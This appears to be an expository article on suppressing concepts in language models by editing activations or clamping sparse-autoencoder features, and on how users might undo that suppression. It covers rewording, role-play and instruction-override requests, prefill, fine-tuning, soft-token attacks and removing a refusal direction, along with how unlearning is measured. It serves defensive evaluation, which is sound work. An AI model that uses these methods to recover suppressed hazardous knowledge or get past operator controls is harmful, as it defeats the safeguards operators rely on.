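# How well concept suppression in language models withstands users who try to undo it

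## What concept suppression does inside a model, and who might try to undo it

Concept suppression edits a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to stop it from expressing a chosen concept or using a chosen body of knowledge. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, don't change. This makes suppression easy to apply and remove, but whatever the model learned about the concept is still there, and a determined user may find a way to recover it.

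Suppose a company runs a biology tutor on a language model. The company (the operator) suppresses the topic of how laboratories reconstruct viruses, but still wants students to get good answers about vaccines. A user who wants the suppressed information can reword the question or fill the prompt with examples. If the model's weights are public, the user can also download them and run the model without the operator's edit. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests suppression on harmless, everyday concepts, using requests that a second language model rewrote to draw those concepts out.

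### Activations and concept directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the activation but reads it and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

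x̃ = x + attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. An edit to the residual stream at one layer reaches every later layer. Those layers also add to the stream and may restore what the edit removed.

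Suppression usually starts from a concept direction, a direction in the space of activations along which the presence of the concept seems to vary. That such directions exist is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

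r = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests and erasing it made them comply with harmful ones, so the direction has a causal role in refusal.

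Difference of means is less effective at steering other concepts (changing activations to alter the output). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present, but for steering it scored only between 0.16 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2. Vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained for steering scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on the same concepts. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore steer it poorly, so an operator who has found one can't assume it will control the concept.

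### Operators that act on a direction

Let h be an activation and u a concept direction of length one. The dot product u·h measures how far h extends along u. A suppression operator is a rule that replaces h with a new activation h′. The common rules are easiest to compare in two dimensions. With u = (1, 0), the first number in h is the amount of the concept and the second stands for everything else. The table applies each rule to h = (3, 4), where the concept is present, and to h = (−3, 4), which points away from the concept.

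| Operator | Rule | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, with a = 5 | h′ = h − a u | (−2, 4) | (−8, 4) |
| Projection | h′ = h − (u·h) u | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Removal of the positive part | h′ = h − max(0, u·h) u | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Cap, with τ = 1 | h′ = h − max(0, u·h − τ) u | (1, 4) | (−3, 4) |

Subtraction is activation addition, the standard steering operation, with a minus sign. It moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the concept is present. In the example, subtracting 5 overshoots by taking the concept component from 3 to −2. An activation with a component of 10 would end at 5 and still carry the concept. The operator has to choose one strength for all inputs, and a strength high enough to suppress the concept where it is strongest most distorts the inputs where it is weak or absent.

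Projection, also called directional ablation, removes however much of the concept's direction each activation contains, leaving a component of zero along that direction. If the direction is the first axis, the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both become (0, 4). The difference between them, which subtracting a fixed vector would preserve, is lost from that point in the computation onward. Arditi and colleagues apply the projection at every layer and token position to keep later layers from writing the direction back into the residual stream.

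Setting the concept component to zero does not necessarily make an activation neutral. If ordinary text without the concept has an average component of 2, a component of 0 is itself unusual. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection, arguing that projection is not guaranteed to produce an activation that is meaningful to the model. In its experiments, projection caused one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, to output nonsense. The paper also notes that projection gives no control over degree, because it either removes the concept component or leaves it in place.

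The last two rules in the table change an activation only if it extends too far towards the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues remove the positive part when they train their vectors, but in their suppression tests they subtract a multiple of the trained vector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses the cap to reduce reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task. The cap is applied at one layer of Qwen3.5-27B to each token of the model's reasoning. When the threshold τ is zero, the cap is the same as removing the positive part. A higher threshold changes fewer activations but lets more of the concept through.

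Some methods also correct the length of the result, since a change in length can disturb later layers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a vector and then rescales the activation to its original length. In the example, subtraction turns (3, 4), which has a length of 5, into (−2, 4), which has a length of about 4.47. Rescaling to length 5 then gives roughly (−2.24, 4.47).

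All four rules in the table leave the second number at 4. In a real model, that number stands for thousands of dimensions. The edit leaves any information about the concept in those dimensions intact. In much of the later evidence, recovery depends on how much of the concept lies outside the direction the operator chose.

### Clamping features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers the operator a finer set of handles. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of learned features, of which only a few are active at a time. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give the standard equations:

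z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, whose entries are called features, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then uses z to rebuild an approximation ĥ of the original activation. One SAE used in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) had about 16,000 features, of which around 59 were active on a typical token. Many features match something people can recognise, such as a topic, which makes them attractive targets for suppression.

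To suppress a concept, the operator clamps the relevant features, which means holding them at a fixed value. The rebuilt activation is never exact, however. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction residual, and throwing it away would damage the model in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. The usual practice, as Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, describe it, is to decode the clamped features and add the residual back. If z′ is the list after clamping, the constant terms cancel:

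h′ = (W_dec z′ + b_dec) + (h − ĥ) = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

For a single feature with value z_j, clamp value c and decoder direction d_j, this becomes h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j. Clamping therefore shifts the activation along one direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature was. Suppose the SAE rebuilds (3, 4) as (3, 3.5), leaving a residual of (0, 0.5), and the concept feature has value 3 along (1, 0). Clamping the feature at 0 changes the decoder's output to (0, 3.5), and adding the residual back gives (0, 4). Clamping it at −5 gives (−5, 4) after the residual is added. Neither clamp changes the residual, so any information it contains about the concept survives.

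Some SAE methods reduce to the plain subtraction described in the previous section. Assogba and colleagues shift chosen features by fixed amounts to defend against jailbreaks (inputs written to obtain output that a model's safeguards should prevent). Because the shift does not depend on the input, it is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to h. The SAE helps the operator choose a better direction for that vector, but it need not run once the operator has computed the vector.

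The effect of clamping a feature depends heavily on the value chosen. Farrell and colleagues clamp a feature only where it is active, and they use a negative value because clamping it at 0 can have almost no effect. In one example, they tested a feature in gemma-2b-it that responds to text on evolution and natural selection, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature clamped at 0, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability.

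Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to expect such results in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. An SAE can split a concept over several features, or a more specialised feature can take over part of a broader one, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent. A strongly negative clamp not only removes the feature but also pushes the activation in the opposite direction, and it may work as much by disrupting the computation as by deleting a fact. The next section covers whether this removes knowledge in any lasting sense.

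### Gates, and the system prompt as a rival

An edit that runs on every input also affects inputs unrelated to the concept. Turani and colleagues measured this effect on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. When one vector was applied to every input, a one-billion-parameter model's score for general usefulness fell to zero. With a gate, the score stayed within 0.01 of the original in all their main tests on Llama models.

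A gate is a test that determines, for each input, whether the suppression applies. If S(h) is the result of some operator, a gated version is

h′ = h + g · (S(h) − h)

where g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 0 the activation passes unchanged, and at g = 1 the full edit applies. A gate value of 0.5 with projection would turn (3, 4) into (1.5, 4).

Gates differ in what they check and how often. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the gate checks the prompt's activations once, and if the condition holds, the edit applies to every token of the reply. *GAPS* (2026) describes gates that vary from token to token and proposes separate gates for individual coordinates of the activation. Turani and colleagues use a small separate text encoder instead of the model's activations. It compares the user's request with clusters of forbidden material, and the edit switches on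 when the similarity reaches a threshold. The conditional clamp of Farrell and colleagues has a built-in gate because it acts only where the feature is active.

A user who wants the concept back can attack the gate as well as the suppression itself. If the gate misses a request, the unmodified model answers it, however strong the suppression would have been. A gate that checks only the prompt can also miss a concept that first appears midway through a long reply. Lowering the gate's threshold catches more requests but brings back some of the side effects that the gate was there to avoid.

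The operator could also use a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the conversation, to tell the model to avoid the topic. This requires no access to activations. In the AxBench comparison, Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered models better than every other method they tried. Prompting also did best in the later suppression tests of *Improved Representation Steering*, where Wu and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 2 for leaving out the concept while remaining fluent and on task. On the largest model, Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, the system prompt scored 1.26 and the best steering vector scored 1.03.

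Those figures come from users who ask for the concept but do not attack the instruction. A user can contradict a system prompt because it shares the context with the user's text. Suppression edits the model's activations instead, which leaves no instruction for the user to contradict. This difference is the main argument for suppression as a defence, and the tests under attack provide direct evidence about it.

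The two methods also differ in how much they lower the probability of the original answers. Turani and colleagues kept their gate but replaced the edit with an instruction to refuse. On a forgetting score based on that probability, the instruction reached 0.13 and the edit 0.68. The model instructed to refuse withheld the answers but still assigned them a high probability.

### What a user can reach

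How much a suppression has to withstand depends on what the user can access. Most cases fall into three levels: text alone, text plus any extra controls the interface offers, and the model's weights.

A user who can only send messages and read replies can try to undo the suppression through the prompt, by rewording the request, searching automatically for a prompt that works, or supplying examples from which the model can pick up the behaviour again. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) assumes a slightly stronger attacker, who also sees the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. These scores make an automated search easier because they show whether a failed attempt came close. A user can also run the search on a public model and try the resulting prompt on the operator's model.

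An interface may offer more than a text box, and each additional control brings its own risk:

- With a system prompt of their own, users can set the terms of the whole conversation.
- With a pre-written start of the reply, which Anthropic calls prefill, users can make the model continue from text that already contains the concept.
- With hosted fine-tuning, users can train the model on examples of their choosing without ever holding the weights. The training may restore the behaviour, or move it away from the direction that the operator's edit acts on.
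- With steering controls, users can change activations directly and push against the suppression, which is called countersteering.

Providers often change the access they offer, so an evaluation has to state which access it assumed. Anthropic's interface returns an error when a model does not support prefill. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, according to a company statement quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft lists hosted fine-tuning for open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and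 gpt-oss-20b.

Someone who holds the weights can leave the suppression out, because it is a step that the operator adds when running the model. Farrell and colleagues therefore see a use for their method where people can reach a model only through an interface, and Turani and colleagues designed theirs for the same setting. Projection is a partial exception because it can be written into the weights. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the direction from every matrix that adds to the residual stream has exactly the same effect as projecting it out while the model runs. A model released in that form includes the edit, but anyone who holds the weights can still retrain it.

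The operator can give different users different levels of access. Li and colleagues suggest serving a restricted model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users, such as virology researchers. Suppression suits this arrangement because the operator can serve both groups from one set of weights by switching the edit on or off. But this also means that the restricted model always runs on the unrestricted model's weights.

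### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

To test whether suppressed knowledge has come back, researchers need questions with known answers. Many studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built as a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They chose material close to dangerous information, such as a precursor or component of it, and removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. The preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions, but the published version has 3,668. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) lists the published questions as 1,273 in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity.

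Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The unmodified model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology part. If suppression lowers such a model's score to about 25%, the model does no better than guessing on this test. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model needs some information about which option is right to miss it that consistently.

Guessing also inflates the starting score. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it answered 560 (44%) of the biology questions correctly. When they asked each question with its options in all 24 possible orders, the model answered only 172 correctly every time, and they ran their tests on those.

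A low score does not show that a suppressed model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. The weights still hold that knowledge, and the score measures the model only with the edit in place, on prompts that resemble the test. Li and colleagues reason that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge, which is a sound inference for a model that never learned the material.

The multiple-choice format also affects how often models refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B WMDP questions without the answer options, and the models refused many of them. With the options included, the models almost never refused, and they were about as accurate on the questions they had previously refused as on the rest. WMDP therefore measures whether a model can pick the right answer, but is weak evidence of whether it would give that answer to a user who asked. A suppression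 method that makes the model refuse could stop such a user and still leave the WMDP score nearly unchanged.

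## Suppressed, removed and recovered knowledge

A user can recover knowledge only if the model still has it. A model with a low WMDP score may lack the knowledge, or may have it but not express it. Any claim that suppression or recovery succeeded depends on distinguishing these two cases.

### Three states behind one low score

A model can stand in three relations to a set of facts:

- Never learned: the training text contained neither the facts nor material from which the model could work them out.
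- Suppressed: training put the facts into the weights and they are still there, but the model as deployed does not express them.
- Removed: training put the facts into the weights and a later change took them out, so that getting them back takes as much help as teaching them to a model that never learned them.

Few researchers have a comparison model that never learned the concept, because making one requires training from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is an exception. It compares a 6.9-billion-parameter baseline, trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, with related models trained on text screened by a blocklist and a classifier. The filtered models only approximate a model that never learned the concept, since a filter can miss documents.

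*SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines unlearning as minimizing the distance D(p_u, p*), where p_u and p* are the output probabilities of the treated model and of a model retrained without the unwanted data, respectively. Because this definition covers only outputs, a suppressed model can meet it on every prompt anyone tries while its weights still hold the facts. Ren and colleagues therefore also sort methods by whether they aim to suppress knowledge or remove it. They class SAE editing as suppression and argue that removal requires changing the weights. They note that data-protection law may demand removal, whereas suppression may be enough to block harmful answers.

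A multiple-choice score can't separate the three states, because a model in any of them can score at guessing level. A suppressed model can also score far lower, depending on how the edit works. Farrell and colleagues distinguish an edit that blocks the right answer, so the model guesses, from one that replaces it with a particular wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator asks one question with its four options in all 24 orders. A guessing model gets about 6 right. A model that always picks option A gets exactly 6 right, because the correct answer comes first in 6 of the orders. A model that has switched to one wrong answer gets none right.

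Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method introduced with the WMDP benchmark, made gemma-2b-it choose option A on 62% of the biology questions, up from 25%. The model's low score came partly from this preference for A, so the score is weak evidence about what knowledge the weights still contain.

### What SAE suppression achieves on ordinary questions

Work on suppressing hazardous knowledge with SAEs starts with Farrell and colleagues, who picked features that were often active on text related to biological weapons and rarely active on Wikipedia text. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 of these features to negative values in gemma-2-2b-it. Clamping could lower the WMDP biology score about as much as RMU did, but it hurt performance more on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

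Farrell and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the edit acted on specific information or just disrupted the model. Whenever a selected feature became active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. This suppressed far less in gemma-2-2b-it, so the choice of clamped feature mattered. In the older gemma-2b-it, clamping a random feature worked as well as clamping the selected one. The SAE in that model may have served mainly to detect biology text, with any large disturbance then enough to spoil the answer.

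Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the clamp switch on less often by raising the level at which a feature counts as active. In their strongest version, when any of ten biology features crosses this threshold, the edit sets a single feature associated with refusal to a large negative value. This lowered gemma-2-2b's biology score from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 3.6 points, while RMU didn't lower it at all. The drop in the biology score is odd, because a negative value should push the model away from refusing. When Khoriaty and colleagues let the model answer a sampled biology question in free text, it produced gibberish, which fits a disrupted computation better than a missing fact.

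Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a gate that judges the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

ρ(x) = (tokens with a selected feature active) / (all tokens in x)

ρ is the fraction of tokens that activate a selected feature, so it is 0.4 if 8 of 20 tokens do. The operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ for ordinary Wikipedia text, so that about 5% of such text would trigger the guardrail. When ρ exceeds the threshold, the guardrail clamps every selected feature on every token. Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 biology questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices. With the guardrail on, the model answered 29.6% of them correctly and kept 99.3% of its score on a similarly filtered set of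 general questions.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use an SAE only to detect the topic. Their method, ARIA, trains a small classifier on three statistics for each feature: how often it is active, its highest value so far, and its highest value within the first 64 tokens of the reply. When the classifier detects the forbidden topic, ARIA makes the model respond "I don't know". This is closer to an output filter than to the clamps described above. Li, Duan and colleagues prove that if the replacement answer itself leaks nothing, leakage cannot exceed the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak, so all the protection depends on the detector.

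The table gives the scores on ordinary questions. The Farrell figures come from Muhamed and colleagues, who reran that method alongside their own. Scores that start at 100% cover only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order.

| Method | Model | Hazard-related questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp, Farrell and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | 100% → 59.2% (biology) | 100% → 99.0% |
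| Higher activation threshold, Khoriaty and colleagues | gemma-2-2b | 58.6% → 29.9% (biology) | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Refusal-feature clamp, Khoriaty and colleagues | gemma-2-2b | 58.6% → 27.2% (biology) | 57.1% → 53.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails, Muhamed and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | 100% → 29.6% (biology) | 100% → 99.3% |
| ARIA, Li, Duan and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B-it | 32.2% → 0% (cybersecurity) | 35.9% → 34.5% |
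| ARIA, Li, Duan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.8% → 0% (cybersecurity) | 36.0% → 35.5% |

The zeros for ARIA do not mean that it suppresses more knowledge than the other methods, because "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, while a guess is right a quarter of the time. The two models also began only 7 or 8 points above guessing, so they had little measurable knowledge to suppress.

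Li, Duan and colleagues also compared ARIA with a model that never learned the target facts, using TOFU's invented authors. That model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 34.4%, because even a wrong answer shares some words with the right one. With ARIA the overlap was 28.6%, less than ignorance of the facts would produce. A statistical test of whether the two models' answer probabilities matched gave a p-value of 0.0001, so an observer with access to those probabilities could tell the models apart.

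The general-knowledge scores are a poor measure of damage close to the suppressed topic. For the biology tests, Farrell, Khoriaty, Muhamed and their colleagues all took their general questions from history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a model used as a biology tutor could answer them correctly and still be unable to explain vaccines.

Muhamed and colleagues ran a closer test on a different subject. They fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter novels, then suppressed its knowledge of the novels while trying to preserve knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about the same world. The model's score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1.

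Narrower targets seem harder to suppress. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried to make models forget individual TOFU authors and found that using standard SAE features damaged knowledge the models were meant to keep almost as much as the target knowledge. They attribute this partly to SAE training, which rewards a feature for how much of the activation it helps to rebuild and so favours whatever makes up most of the activation. In one Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much energy (average squared length) as the three strongest directions left in the target authors' activations after the researchers subtracted the background. Their own SAE also learns to group different phrasings about one author and separate them from other text. It suppressed the target more selectively than standard SAEs did.

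### A model that understands French but does not write it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a clear case of knowledge that was suppressed but not removed. Switching off a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 made the model write in another language instead of French. The model still understood French, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, held up.

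Language suits this kind of test because a model that can't write French can still show that it understands a French sentence by responding in English. There is no comparably convenient check for hazardous knowledge, so it is harder to tell whether a model that doesn't state the facts still has them.

The result may not carry over fully to facts. The choice of language determines the form of a whole reply, so a single feature might control it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of multilingual generation in Gemma 3 and other models, treats the choice of language and the content as separate parts of the computation. A fact about a virus is part of the content. To suppress it, an edit has to interfere with finding the fact or with stating it, and there may be no single feature that controls this.

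The WMDP results also differ from the French one. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognise the right answer, which is closer to comprehension than to production. The French edit did not affect comprehension, but the biology clamps lowered recognition. Either the clamps affected more of the model's use of the facts, or they were strong enough to disrupt the model generally. The gibberish that Khoriaty and colleagues observed and the random-feature result in gemma-2b-it both suggest general disruption, at least in those two models.

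Some of the biology evidence resembles the French case. Farrell and colleagues found that a clamp changed the model's answer in 2 to 24 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, depending on the feature and the question. Where it changed only 2, the model still answered correctly in the other 22, so the fact was clearly still available. The French experiment shows that a model can fall silent with its understanding intact, but only tests on biology can show how much understanding a particular biology clamp leaves.

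### Looking for suppressed knowledge in the activations

If answers are unreliable evidence, activations might be better. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measurement that requires no answer from the model and no attack. They take a question about a named subject, such as Harry Potter's best friends, and a version that hides the name. Subtracting the activation for the anonymous question from the activation for the original cancels much of what the two have in common, such as grammar, and leaves the contribution of the name:

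Δv = h(question with the name) − h(question without it)

The hypothesis is that a subject's name moves a model in a consistent direction if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and in scattered directions otherwise. Peleg and colleagues divide the questions into ten batches, average the direction in each, and compute one minus the mean squared cosine between the averages. The result is 0 if all the averages point the same way, 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 if they are at right angles.

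In all ten models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors gave more scattered directions than 96 questions about Harry Potter, with an average gap of 0.69. Part of that gap may come from the variety of subjects alone, since TOFU describes 200 separate authors and the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world.

The measurement is less decisive after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues applied five weight-changing methods to three models, then tried to recover the knowledge with four kinds of attack. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery from in-context examples (rank correlation of about −0.5). But the direction of the relationship depended on the attack, so a high scatter score doesn't guarantee that the knowledge can't be recovered.

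They did not test suppression that leaves the weights alone. For that kind, the result depends heavily on where the measurement is made. If an operator edits the activations at layer 10, the earlier layers compute the same thing as in the original model on the same text. A measurement there would find the knowledge however well the edit worked. Only measurements downstream of the edit could show how much of the signal still reaches the output.

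### Counting recovery with valid flips

An attack can raise a suppressed model's score without recovering anything that the edit had suppressed. Cui and colleagues avoid this by counting only valid flips, cases in which the original model shows the behaviour and the suppressed model does not. Let M be the original model, M_s the suppressed one and M_a the suppressed one under attack. B equals 1 when a model shows the behaviour on an input x, and 0 when it doesn't. Then

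V = {x : B(M(x)) = 1 and B(M_s(x)) = 0}

recovery rate = share of the inputs in V for which B(M_a(x)) = 1

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly before suppression and 30 after it. Those 30 consist of 20 of the original 60 and 10 that the original model got wrong. The valid flips are the 40 questions that the model got right before suppression but not after. If an attack raises the total score to 55, the model has regained 25 of the 30 lost points, or 83%. But if the 55 correct answers are 20 valid flips, the 20 questions that the edit never affected and 15 that the original model got wrong, the recovery rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Even 50% overstates what the attack brought back, because guessing alone would restore about a quarter of the flips on a four-option test.

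This problem occurs in real audits. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models' answers about famous people matched reference answers. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.794. One version that had supposedly forgotten ten of these people scored 0.868 before any attack, and an audit that changed its activations raised the score to 0.930. Unlearning had not lowered the average score, so the rise is not evidence of recovery. The paper's Harry Potter test excluded every question that the original and unlearned models both got right or both got wrong. The remaining 35 questions are close to a set of valid flips, but the rule would also keep a question that only the unlearned model got right.

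For WMDP, Cui and colleagues use only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices. Each order in which the clamp causes a wrong answer counts as one valid flip, and an attack must restore the right answer in that order. One question can produce up to 24 flips, so the flips are not independent facts, and the 91 in their test could have come from as few as four questions.

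The filter can also leave very few cases to test. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues clamped features to make a model refuse harmful requests, so the suppressed behaviour was answering them. The clamped model refused 203 of 520 requests, but only 24 of these were valid flips. In the other 179 cases, the original model had already refused or opened with a safety warning. A different set of features left just two valid cases, and in both the original "answer" was repeated punctuation or tokens. An automatic check had accepted them because they contained no refusal phrases. Counts of recoveries have the same weakness, since a reply that no longer refuses may still be nonsense. Cui and colleagues therefore record separately whether the recovered reply resembles the original model's answer.

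### When an attack supplies the answer

Even a valid flip can mislead if the attack contains the missing information. The model may then answer correctly because the attack re-taught it that information, which can look just like recovering suppressed knowledge.

Muhamed and colleagues' relearning test can't show how much knowledge RMU left behind, because they fine-tuned models on the same WMDP biology questions they used to measure accuracy. The RMU model eventually scored higher than the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning, but a model that had never learned the facts could also have improved. The test is more informative when accuracy stays near 25% even though the attacker has supplied the answers, because the defence has then withstood a stronger attack than an attempt at recovery.

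An attack can re-teach a model the answers in much less obvious ways than training it on the test. Attacks that optimise a separate prompt or activation change for each question usually optimise towards the correct answer. Picking one of four options takes only two bits of information, which the prompt or activation change can easily carry. On WMDP, Cui and colleagues optimise their activation changes towards the correct option for each question. A useful control would optimise towards a wrong option under the same limits. If that worked equally often, success with the right option would not show that the model had kept the fact.

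*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case of this problem. A model normally converts each token of the prompt into a fixed vector before the first layer. A soft token is a vector inserted directly at that point. It can take any value, so it need not correspond to a word. An auditor who has the model's weights appends a few soft tokens to a question and adjusts them until the model produces a chosen text. The audit is based on the assumption that if unlearning worked, the unlearned model should need more soft tokens than the original to produce that text.

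Chen, Xu and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with TOFU and seven unlearning methods. In Llama-2, the model fine-tuned on the invented authors needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to produce the target answers, compared with 3.06 to 3.40 for the unlearned models and 3.07 for the base model, which had not been trained on those authors. The differences were far from statistically significant, and with a longer search, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer in every model.

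A second experiment ruled out the possibility that all seven unlearning methods had simply failed. Chen, Xu and colleagues generated strings of random characters, which no model could have learned, and searched for soft tokens that would produce them. A single soft token could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. A random string of 150 characters drawn from 94 symbols contains about 980 bits of information, and one soft token consists of thousands of adjustable numbers, so the attack had ample capacity to encode the whole text itself.

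The result shows that this attack succeeds whether or not a model has the knowledge, so its success is not evidence that the unlearning worked or that it failed. The seven unlearning methods all changed weights, but the same argument applies to suppression during inference. It also applies to any other attack flexible enough to write the answer into the model, including a vector added to the activations and optimised for one question.

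One remedy is to run the same attack on facts the model never knew. If an attack restores 70% of suppressed answers but also produces 65% of invented ones, only the 5-point difference suggests retained knowledge. The invented facts should match the suppressed ones in length and format, since a short answer is easier to force than a long one. They must also be new to the model, and Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that TOFU's fictional authors are guaranteed to be unknown only to models published before the benchmark. With models trained on filtered text, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, researchers can instead keep the questions the same and vary the training.

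Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on some of the suppressed facts and test it on others. If training on one half of a topic brings back the other half, the training examples can't have supplied those answers directly. This works only if the two halves are independent. An attacker who supplies an author's city of birth has also revealed the country. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) built datasets to distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, and its attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy when used against several weight-changing methods.

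Attacks that search for an input can follow the same rule. The tester optimises a single prompt or vector on some questions and applies it unchanged to the rest, so it cannot carry a separate answer for each question. Some attacks avoid the problem by adding no facts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) takes questions that the original model answered correctly, identifies the words in each that this model relied on, and emphasises those words in the prompt. This gives the unlearned model no new information about the answer, so if it starts answering correctly more often than chance would explain, the knowledge must have come from its weights.

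## Rewording the request

Any user can reword a request, since this requires only a text box. Rewording is also useful to testers, because wording that gives no clue to the answer can't re-teach the model anything.

A paraphrase changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as somebody else, such as a teacher helping a student. A fictional framing places the request inside a story, and an instruction override is an instruction to ignore the operator's rules. Assogba and colleagues divide such attacks into wrapper attacks, which leave the request intact inside a template, and re-writer attacks, which replace its wording, often with the help of another language model.

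Attackers developed most of these techniques against models trained to refuse harmful requests. A refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, so a user may be able to prevent it just by changing the request's apparent purpose. Rewording can defeat a clamp on a feature only by changing the activations the clamp depends on, because there is no rule for the user to override. Suppression that works by making the model refuse is an exception, and it can fail in the same ways as ordinary refusal.

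### Two ways past the edit

A reworded request can succeed either because the edit never switches on or because it switches on but is too weak. Suppose an operator subtracts 5 along a concept direction whenever a gate detects the topic, and the model expresses the concept if more than 2 remains along that direction.

| Request | Concept component before the edit | Gate | Component after the edit |
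|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4 | on | −1 |
| Paraphrase that the gate misses | 4 | off | 4 |
| Framing that evokes the concept more strongly | 9 | on | 4 |

Both reworded requests leave a component of 4, so the model's replies may look the same. A stronger edit would stop the third request but not the second, which can only be stopped by a gate that recognises more wordings. An operator can tell which failure occurred by rerunning the reworded request with the gate forced on, since the concept will disappear if the failure was in the gate.

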